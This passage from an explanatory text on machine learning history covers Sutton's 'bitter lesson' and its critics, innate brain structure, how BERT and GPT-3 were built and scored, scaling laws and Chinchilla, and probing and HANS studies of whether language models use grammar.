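Researchers who care about the long run should therefore work on search and learning. Sutton supports the second and third premises with cases. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. In the 1970s, statistical methods beat speech recognisers that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Go and computer vision later followed the same pattern. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers find the losing approach satisfying.

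Sutton objects to building in hand-made theories of what minds contain, such as "simple ways to think about space", about other agents or about symmetry, because the world's complexity is endless and no list of such ideas will cover it. He thinks researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. Tree search and gradient-based training clearly qualify. Convolution is harder to classify, since it is a simple way to think about space and symmetry, yet Sutton cites networks that use it as a success. Soar is also hard to classify. Its rules for air combat are what Sutton warns against, but chunking is a general method of learning, and he gives no test for whether a fixed set of memories counts as a method or as a theory of how people think.

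These cases were also well suited to learning. Go programs need only computing power to play millions of games, and the rules determine who won. Photographs and speech recordings exist in huge numbers. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about problems where data is scarce or success is hard to measure.

The scaling laws fitted to language models in 2020 made the third premise quantitative, but Sutton has doubted that these models follow the lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that they use massive computing power, but said they are also a way of putting in large amounts of human knowledge, since they learn from what people wrote. He expects systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was eventually surpassed.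 *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which Sutton wrote with David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, makes a similar case.

On this view, language models are at the stage Go programs had reached with AlphaGo, before AlphaGo Zero. The comparison is reasonable, but it also shows how hard the next step may be, because most of what people want from a language model has no equivalent of a final score. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but they start from a model already trained on human text, which is closer to AlphaGo's approach than to AlphaGo Zero's.

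### Brooks, Marcus and Lake

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that these systems still depend on human ingenuity, but in places where it is easier to overlook. People designed convolution, and training would take many times more computation if a network had to learn for itself that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose the network design and training procedure for each problem, and they collect and label the data. In one of Brooks's examples, a network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do this, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but recognising a colour under changing light is difficult and the network had not learned to do it. Brooks argues that adding labelled pictures until it learned would be just another way of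 building the knowledge in.

The other half of Brooks's reply concerns the data, money and power that learning requires. Brooks notes that networks may need billions of examples where a person needs a handful, and that only very large companies can afford the biggest training runs. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for a chip's computing power was growing from one year to twenty. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Special-purpose chips use less power but tie the hardware to one kind of network. Brooks concludes that the better lesson is to count all the resources a solution requires, including human work.

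A vision transformer built by Google researchers in 2020 soon tested the point about convolution directly. It cuts a picture into patches and learns during training how they relate. It did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks after pretraining on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but better after pretraining on 300 million. Convolution's built-in assumption had substituted for data, so it became less useful as data became plentiful. This supports Sutton about the long run and Brooks about how much the learned approach requires. Despite Brooks's warning about chips, training runs kept growing because companies bought more of them. AlphaZero had already used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate its practice games. But Sutton's first premise requires computation to get cheaper, not just companies to spend more on it.

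Marcus disputed DeepMind's account of the Go programs in January 2018, before MuZero and Sutton's essay. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus replied that its tree search, its convolutional layers, the rules of Go and its use of rotated boards were all innate, meaning that the program did not learn them. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program had only the convolutional layers, and Marcus suspected that it would have failed at Go. If so, AlphaGo Zero's success is evidence for building in the right things. The programs were also narrow in ways that people are not. Each trained copy played a single game on a board of fixed size, and could not have identified a symmetrical position or played to lose.

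Marcus also predicted that DeepMind would probably need more innate machinery to play both Atari games and board games than either program had on its own. MuZero played both with less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero, because it learned the rules that its search relied on. In Marcus's formula, innate knowledge (k) fell without a loss of ability. The innate algorithms (a) fell much less, because MuZero kept the tree search and added a designed division into three networks. The prediction was mostly wrong about knowledge, but Marcus's more modest claim that none of these programs was a blank slate still holds.

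Marcus also objects to the method of removing parts from a program until it barely works. Researchers who do this may find the minimum for one kind of task, but they have no reason to expect it to be enough for other kinds. He would start instead with what studies of infants and adults suggest is innate, such as representations of objects, places and causes.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, proposed such a starting point in 2016. It consists of an early grasp of physics and of other people's goals, the ability to build causal models from reusable parts, and the use of past learning to speed up new learning. The paper's main example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's program practiced each game for about 924 hours and the human player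 it was compared with practiced for two, yet the program scored less than a tenth as much as the human on Frostbite. People can also switch at once to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, while the program would need retraining.

Marcus acknowledges that Lake and colleagues did not say their ingredients had to be innate. Their argument concerns what a system must have by the time it faces a new task, so a network that learned a grasp of physics through training would meet their standard. Later work weakened the argument from practice time. MuZero's most data-efficient version used 200 million frames per game, or about 926 hours, but in 2021 a modified version called EfficientZero exceeded average human scores across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. The improvement came from a better training method rather than a built-in theory of physics.

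### How much of the brain is built in

Marcus and Zador both appeal to biology, where there is strong evidence that animals are not born as blank slates. Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents. Natural selection favours such instincts because an animal that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth will usually outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. Learning is worth the delay when it eventually leads to better performance, or when the environment changes too fast for instincts to adapt. Marcus adds that a newborn brain has its basic structure even if its neurons have never been able to pass signals to each other.

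Genome size limits how detailed this inheritance can be. A full wiring list for a human brain would fill about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times the 750 megabytes the human genome holds. Even the marbled lungfish's genome, over 40 times the size of the human one, would be too small by a factor of about 15,000. But a tiny animal's genome can be large enough. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Naming one neuron out of 302 takes a little over eight bits, so the whole list needs about 7 kilobytes. The worm's genome of 100 million letters could hold that list thousands of times over, and the wiring is nearly the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

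People who favour learning can take the calculation for humans as proof that experience must supply nearly all the detail in a brain. Zador emphasises the wiring rules that fit in the genome, because evolution has selected the ones that produce useful circuits. A rule can be far shorter than the wiring it produces. The genome could wire a brain as a grid with only the instruction to connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours. Zador's other example, the instruction to find the network that plays Go best given the rules, is also very short and determines the value of every parameter. But AlphaGo Zero needed millions of practice games to carry out that instruction, and most people would call that learning.

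A genome of 750 megabytes is too small to list the brain's wiring, but it has room for a general learning algorithm, many specific instincts, or both, so neither position is ruled out. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) compressed the connection strengths of several artificial networks by orders of magnitude. Networks rebuilt from the compressed version could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any new learning. A small genome is therefore compatible with a good deal of innate skill.

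The main opposing view is that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the human brain, repeats the same basic circuit everywhere. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed this in 1978, and suggested that areas of the neocortex do different jobs mainly because they receive different inputs. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer turned brain theorist, popularised the idea in *On Intelligence* (2004) and argued that this circuit runs a single learning algorithm for sight, hearing, movement and language. Experiments on ferrets give the idea some support. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound, it developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, much as visual cortex does. Zador partly agrees, noting that visual and auditory cortex are wired quite similarly, though each has its peculiarities.

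Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes the idea further in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He estimates that 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, learns from scratch, meaning that its output is useless to the animal until it has learned. The brainstem and hypothalamus make up most of the rest, and contain reflexes, drives and the signals that set goals for the learning parts. The genome still specifies the learning algorithm and the large-scale connections between regions, so even the learning parts are not a blank slate.

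Byrnes's view is consistent with the instincts of colts and deer mice if those instincts depend mainly on structures outside the cortex. A newborn's interest in faces could likewise come from the brainstem. The remaining disagreement is about whether the cortex itself contains inherited knowledge. The fusiform face area is a hard case because it develops in about the same place in nearly everyone. A nativist can take this as evidence of a built-in face processor, while someone who shares Byrnes's view can reply that inherited long-range connections bring the right kind of visual input to that spot, where the cortex learns to process faces.

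If Hawkins and Byrnes are right, most of the brain resembles one large trained network more than it resembles Yamakawa's set of separately designed organs. Hawkins still thinks that engineers need to copy the cortex's particular algorithm, and in Byrnes's account the learner's goals depend on a much smaller part that evolution designed, so neither concludes that any large network would be enough.

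## How BERT and GPT-3 were built and what they scored, 2018 to 2020

By 2018, language researchers had made part of the change that vision researchers made after AlexNet. They trained word features on unlabelled text, but usually fed them into a separate network designed for one task, such as answering questions or comparing sentences. That year, OpenAI's first GPT model showed that a single pretrained transformer could replace many of these designs. In October, Google published BERT, which set new records on eleven language tasks.

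### BERT and the missing word

The first GPT read text only from left to right. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, argued that this was a handicap, because the words after a gap often reveal as much about it as the words before. But a network that reads in both directions can't train by predicting the next word, because that word is already in its input. They instead hid some of the words and trained the network to predict them.

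BERT's training program picks 15% of the tokens, which are words or pieces of words, for the network to predict. The BERT paper uses the example sentence "my dog is hairy". If the program picks "hairy", it replaces the word with a blank marker 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time (giving "my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10% of the time. In each case, BERT gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of "hairy". The program doesn't always use the blank marker because the marker never appears in the tasks BERT is meant for. Since any visible word might be wrong, the network also has to work out what fits at every position, not just at the blanks.

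BERT also trained on pairs of passages, predicting whether the second followed the first in the original text. A sentence about buying milk, for example, is more likely to follow "the man went to the store" than one about penguins.

The larger version of BERT has 24 layers and 340 million parameters, and the smaller one has 12 layers and 110 million. Both were trained on 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia, with about 40 passes over the text. Training the larger version took four days on 64 of Google's special-purpose chips.

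To apply BERT to a task, a developer adds a small output layer and continues training the whole network on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. SQuAD, for instance, is a set of 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of the passage. The larger BERT represents each token i by a list of 1,024 numbers, Tᵢ. Fine-tuning adds one new list of the same length, S, for the start of the answer and another for the end. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

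P(i) = e^(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(S·Tⱼ)

where S·Tᵢ means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The end of the answer works the same way. The part of the network that is specific to SQuAD therefore has 2,048 parameters, compared with 340 million that come from pretraining. Fine-tuning took an hour at most on one of Google's cloud processors.

BERT beat systems with far more task-specific design. GLUE is a collection of language tests, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On eight of them, the best systems before the first GPT averaged 74.0, GPT averaged 75.1 and the larger BERT averaged 82.1. On the test of recognising grammatical sentences, the score rose from 35.0 before GPT to 60.5 with the larger BERT. SQuAD is a question-answering test scored by the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. People scored 91.2, and the best earlier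 entry, a combination of several networks, scored 91.7. A single BERT scored 91.8, and seven combined scored 93.2. On a harder version that includes unanswerable questions, BERT raised the record from 78.0 to 83.1, still below the human score of 89.5.

Devlin and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to measure what it contributes. When they trained the smaller BERT without the passage-pairing task, its SQuAD score on development data fell only from 88.5 to 87.9. When they also restricted it to processing text from left to right, the score fell to 77.8. Adding a new two-way layer during fine-tuning raised it to 84.9. Tripling the number of parameters in the original model raised the score from 88.5 to 90.9, so on this task the direction of processing mattered more than the difference in size.

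Larger versions of BERT still did better on every test used to compare sizes. On one of the GLUE tests, accuracy rose from 77.9% with three layers to 86.6% with the full 24. It also rose by eight points on a test with only 3,600 labelled examples, where a large network might be expected to memorise the examples and do badly on new ones. BERT is good evidence that general pretraining can replace task-specific designs, and some evidence that scale helps, but its results also depended on a clever choice of what to predict.

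### A formula for the loss

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers measured the effect of scale much more systematically. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next token. With plenty of text and training time, the loss followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³, that depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so each doubling cuts the loss by about 5%. Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and for computing power (0.050).

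OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion, about 117 times as many. Since 117^(−0.076) is about 0.70, the formula predicts a loss about 30% lower for GPT-3. The predicted loss falls from 2.30 to 1.60, so the probability the model assigns to the actual next token roughly doubles in a typical case, from about 10% (e^(−2.30)) to about 20% (e^(−1.60)).

The calculation is only approximate for GPT-3, because OpenAI stopped training it well before the loss had levelled off. Besides the number of parameters, the amount of training text also grew, from 40 gigabytes to 570, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3.

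The formula leaves out the shape of the network because shape had little effect on the loss. A transformer with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But the choice of a transformer did matter. Older recurrent networks matched transformers on tokens near the beginning of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where there was more context to use.

The formula doesn't describe what forms inside the network. Kaplan and colleagues compare their results to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. A network with six layers can't carry out the same sequence of steps as one with 48, yet their losses are nearly equal. Predicting the loss well therefore provides no evidence about whether larger networks divide their work as brains do.

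The formula also predicts ability only indirectly. Kaplan and colleagues did not know whether a lower loss would keep improving performance on useful tasks, and they warned that its smooth decline might hide sudden changes in what models could do. They also had no theory to explain the formula, so it was hard to say how far it could be trusted. GPT-3 was partly a test of both the formula and the link between loss and performance.

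### How OpenAI trained GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3 as nearly the same design as GPT-2, but much larger. GPT-3 has 96 layers, represents each token with 12,288 numbers and can take in 2,048 tokens at once. It processes text from left to right and is trained only to predict the next token. The main design change is that some layers attend only to nearby tokens, which saves computation.

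A simple rule estimates the cost of training such a network:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. A machine that carries out 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about ten years to do this. The total is nearly 600 times what Brown and colleagues estimate for the larger BERT.

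Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from it down to about 570 gigabytes. It trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled text of known quality, kept mainly the pages with high scores, and removed near-duplicates. It then added two collections of books, English Wikipedia and WebText2, which consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points from other users. Common Crawl made up 82% of the collection but 60% of the text used in training. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but used less than half of the Common Crawl pages.

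OpenAI also trained seven smaller models, starting at 125 million parameters, on the same mixture and the same number of tokens. These models are better evidence about scale than comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3, because the data and basic design stay the same. With these and some even smaller models, OpenAI found that the trend in loss continued over another hundredfold increase in computing power, with only a slight deviation.

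### Learning from examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning BERT for a new task takes thousands of labelled examples and produces a separate copy of the network. Brown and colleagues instead put a description of the task, or a few examples, in GPT-3's input and left its parameters unchanged. They call this in-context learning.

One of their tasks moves letters from the end of a word to the beginning. A short prompt for it could look like this:

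lyinevitab = inevitably
phantele = elephant
brellaum =

GPT-3 continues this like any other unfinished text, by predicting the next token, adding it to the text, and repeating. The first two lines make it more likely that the third will continue with a rearrangement of the letters on the left, so a model that has picked up the pattern will write "umbrella". Web pages are full of lists, tables and other repeated patterns, so being able to continue them reduces the pretraining loss, even though nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to learn from examples.

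Given an instruction but no examples ("zero-shot"), GPT-3 solved 3.7% of these puzzles. It solved 22% with one example and 38% with 100 examples ("few-shot"). The task is harder for GPT-3 than it looks because the model receives tokens rather than letters, so it must have learned how each token is spelled. It almost never reversed a word correctly, however many examples it had.

Larger models generally gained more from examples in the prompt, as on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Without examples, the prompt doesn't indicate that the answer must be exactly one word. When Brown and colleagues added examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, accuracy fell by almost 20% in the smallest model but rose from 76% to 86% in GPT-3. The two models had the same design and were trained on the same text.

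It is less clear whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in the prompt or recognises one it met in training. Brown and colleagues think this varies by task. GPT-3 must have learned French during training to be able to translate it, but scrambled words are unlikely to appear on web pages, so it probably learned to unscramble them from the prompt.

### What GPT-3 could and could not do

GPT-3 beat the best specially trained systems on some tests and was far behind on others. The scores below are percentages or similar measures out of 100.

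| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| Causes and effects (COPA) | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| Average of eight language tasks (SuperGLUE) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| School English exams (RACE, high school) | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| Reading with calculation (DROP) | 36.5 | 89.1 |
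| Same word, same meaning? (WiC) | 49.4 | 76.1 |

The trivia result is impressive because the earlier system could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had only its parameters. GPT-3's SuperGLUE average was well below the record but slightly above the 69.0 of the larger BERT, which was fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, while GPT-3 was given 32 per task. About 80 readers could tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For the smallest model, the figure was 76%.

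Its results in arithmetic depended heavily on the length of the numbers:

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 also got 29% of two-digit multiplications right. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit sums only half the time and got less than 10% on the other arithmetic tasks. Of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, only 17 appeared in GPT-3's training text, so it had not simply memorised the answers. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. But it did much worse on five digits than on three, whereas someone who has mastered the school method does nearly as well on both.

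On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance with any prompt wording the researchers tried. On the three parts of ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, it scored 37%, 34% and 40%, where guessing gives about 33%. Both tests require comparing two pieces of text, and Brown and colleagues suspected that reading in only one direction was part of the problem. BERT, which reads in both directions, scored 69.6% on WiC with about one five-hundredth as many parameters. But BERT also had the large advantage of fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show how much the direction of reading mattered.

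Some test questions may have been in GPT-3's training text. OpenAI tried to remove them, but a bug left many in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues therefore rescored each test without the suspect questions. Most results barely changed, but the physics score fell by three points, so GPT-3's lead on that test is doubtful.

Brown and colleagues listed many limits of GPT-3. It repeated or contradicted itself in long texts, and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. It needed far more text than a person sees in a lifetime, and its training gave every token equal weight, regardless of importance. It had no experience of images or of acting in the physical world. It also reproduced stereotypes from its data, and its answers were hard to explain. Brown and colleagues concluded that scaling up prediction alone would probably reach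 a limit, and suggested adding feedback from people, reinforcement learning and images, all of which developers later pursued.

### The Chinchilla correction

GPT-3 was large for the amount of text it was trained on, as Kaplan and colleagues had advised. They had calculated that ten times the computing power should go towards a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. This looks odd given their own exponents, which imply that doubling the data reduces the loss slightly more than doubling the parameters does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so it seemed efficient to build a very large model and stop its training early.

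Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the loss with a formula that has three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. For a given amount of computing C, taken as 6ND, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). This fit gave an exponent of 0.46, and two other analyses gave 0.49 and 0.50, while Kaplan and colleagues had 0.73. An exponent near 0.5 means that with ten times the computing power, both the model and the training text should grow about threefold.

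Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to how the training schedule was set. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to the parameters as training goes on, and this schedule works best if it ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models and measured the loss at points along the way. The loss halfway through a run is worse than the loss at the end of a run planned to stop there, so their method underestimated what models could achieve with less training. Most of their models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

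Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion with a model called Chinchilla. It used the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On exam questions from 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. By the same estimates, a model of GPT-3's size needed about four trillion tokens, some 13 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on, and OpenAI could have used the same computing power to train a better model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

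Chinchilla is consistent with the case that scale yields ability, since it too improved by training on more text. But it shows that parameter count alone is a poor measure of scale, and that a mistake in a fitted formula can misdirect very expensive decisions for two years. The new formula also has limits. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large models to compare, and they saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets.

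### What people designed in BERT and GPT-3

Both models count as learned systems because training set their parameters. People made all of the following choices beforehand:

| Choice | BERT (larger version) | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | All positions, in every layer | Earlier positions only; some layers cover just nearby ones |
| Direction of reading | Both | Left to right |
| Tokenisation | 30,000 word pieces | About 50,000 word pieces |
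| Objective | Hidden tokens, and whether two passages belong together | Next token |
| Data selection | Books and Wikipedia, without lists and tables | Filtered web pages, with extra weight on Wikipedia and linked pages |
| Layers and numbers per token | 24 and 1,024 | 96 and 12,288 |
| Adapting to a task | New output layer and further training | Instructions or examples in the prompt |

Some of the choices had effects that adding parameters did not easily remove. GPT-3 reused a tokeniser that OpenAI had developed for almost entirely English text, and Brown and colleagues suggest this as a reason it translated into Romanian so much worse than into French or German. Data selection is hard to place in Marcus's formula, which treats experience as separate from what the designer builds in. OpenAI's filter favoured pages resembling those Reddit users had found worth sharing, so people's judgements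 about good writing influenced what GPT-3 learned, even though nobody wrote them into the network.

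## What BERT and GPT-3 were taken to show, 2019 to 2022

High scores did not show how BERT and GPT-3 arrived at their answers. Some researchers looked for structure inside the networks, mostly in BERT, because Google had published its parameters. Others wrote tests that a model would fail if it had learned a shortcut instead of the task itself. By 2020 there was good evidence that BERT had learned a lot of grammar but often answered without using it.

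### Grammar inside BERT

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property of a text from another network's internal activity. To test whether BERT represents parts of speech, they run sentences through BERT without changing its parameters, record the list of numbers it produces for each word, and train the probe to tell nouns from verbs using only those numbers. If the probe also works on new sentences, they conclude that BERT encodes the distinction.

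Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, did this for eight kinds of linguistic label. Older language software had handled several of them in separate stages. One program tagged the parts of speech, the next worked out the grammar, another decided who did what to whom, and a later one found which expressions referred to the same person or thing. To locate this information in BERT, Tenney and colleagues trained one probe on the input layer alone, another on the input and layer 1, and so on upwards. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer ℓ by the improvement Δ that it brought:

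expected layer = Σ ℓΔ / Σ Δ

If layers 1, 2 and 3 added 6, 3 and 1 points and later layers added nothing, the expected layer would be (1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 10, or 1.5. The real results followed the order of the old software, with parts of speech earliest, then phrases, grammatical links, the roles of participants and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. The order was generally the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

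BERT was also more flexible than a series of separate programs. In a sentence that began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on early layers labelled Toronto as a city. After later layers identified Toronto as the object of "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, which is correct because the sentence is about a sports team.

A probe can also look for the structure of a whole sentence. In "The dog that chased the cats barked", the word next to "barked" is "cats", but "barked" belongs grammatically with "dog". Linguists draw such a sentence as a tree, with links from "barked" to "dog", from "dog" to "chased" and from "chased" to "cats". "Dog" is therefore one step from "barked", and "cats" is three steps away. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning of Stanford University tested whether BERT's activity contains these distances. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021)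 explains their method. The probe learns one table of numbers, B, which transforms the activity h of every word, and it predicts the distance between words u and v as

d(u, v) = ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖²

The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two transformed lists. A tree fits this formula exactly if every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. For example, if "barked" is at (0, 0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0, 0), "chased" at (1, 1, 0) and "cats" at (1, 1, 1), the squared distance from "barked" is 1 for "dog" and 3 for "cats", the same as the number of links between them in the tree.

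The probe recovered about 82% of the links in the reference trees from the best layer of the larger BERT, compared with about 60% from a network with random connection strengths. BERT's training had included no trees or grammatical labels. Later researchers tried the probe on a version of BERT trained on many languages. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), a single table B worked for all the languages they tested, so the model seems to store grammar in a form partly shared across languages.

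### Why a probe can mislead

A probe is itself trained, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network contains. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from 1 to 45, fixed wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be 17. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the random one.

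A simple linear probe of ELMo, a recurrent network that preceded BERT, got 97.2% of real parts of speech right and 71.2% of random tags. A more powerful probe got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on real grammar revealed little about ELMo. On the task of finding the word that each word depends on, a similar probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes scored higher on parts of speech with ELMo's first layer than with its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective with the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Tenney and colleagues compared layers by their probes' scores, so their finding that BERT contains each kind of information is more certain than the exact layer where they located it.

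*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble language, because they give each word one fixed label, so "love" would have to be always a noun or always a verb. The ideal learner for such a task would simply memorise the labels. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested probes differently, by replacing words with invented ones that kept the grammar, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The probes did much worse, though usually still better than simple baselines, so they had been relying partly on which words tend to occur together.

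Researchers now apply the same probes to much larger models, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses Hewitt and Manning's formula. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as an open question whether such probes detect abstract grammar or surface cues that usually accompany it. Even a perfect probe would only find a pattern in a network, and as Tenney and colleagues warned, finding a pattern does not reveal how the network uses it.

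### Right answers for the wrong reasons

One test showed how large the gap can be between containing information and using it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied how models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers usually trained models for this task on MNLI, a set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, and BERT got 84% of MNLI's test pairs right. But a model can get many of these pairs right by assuming that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other one. This shortcut correctly predicts that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but wrongly predicts that it also follows from "The actor was paid by the judge". MNLI's training pairs include 2,158 that support the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it.

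McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS by writing 30 sentence templates and generating 1,000 sentence pairs from each. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs. Some pairs target narrower versions of it, such as assuming that if a sentence is true, any unbroken run of words in it is also true. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but doesn't imply it.

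BERT almost always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. It was wrong on every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did best, at 49%, on recognising that sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" don't mean that the doctor resigned.

BERT probably had the information it needed. Other research had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Its further training on MNLI had done little to make it use this information here. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 training pairs built like those in HANS, but not taken from it, BERT did very well on HANS. But if the added pairs included passive sentences only where the second sentence did not follow from the first, BERT got 0% on passives where it did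 follow.

Small recent models still tend to use the shortcut, though less than BERT does. The BERT figures below come from a new test in *UNMASK* (2026), and those for two models from 2024 come from *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026).

| Accuracy on HANS | Second sentence follows | Second sentence does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MNLI | over 97% | about 5% |
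| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 98.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 99.5% | 43.4% |
| Online workers | 75% | 77% |

The online workers made about as many mistakes overall as the two newer models, but their errors were balanced, so they weren't using the shortcut. Linguists got 97% right. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that larger versions of Llama 3.1 clearly outperformed smaller ones, and that a single worked example in the prompt greatly helped all of them. Almost none of HANS appeared in the training text they checked, so memorised answers don't explain the improvement. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Strengthening the parts of its attention mechanism that handle one type of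 grammatical link raised this to 54.9%, which is weak evidence that the model had grammatical knowledge it wasn't fully using. Developers of the leading models of 2026 don't usually publish HANS scores.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, examined a starker case, a test in which a model gets a claim and a reason and has to pick the assumption that connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, just below the 80% scored by people without training in the task.

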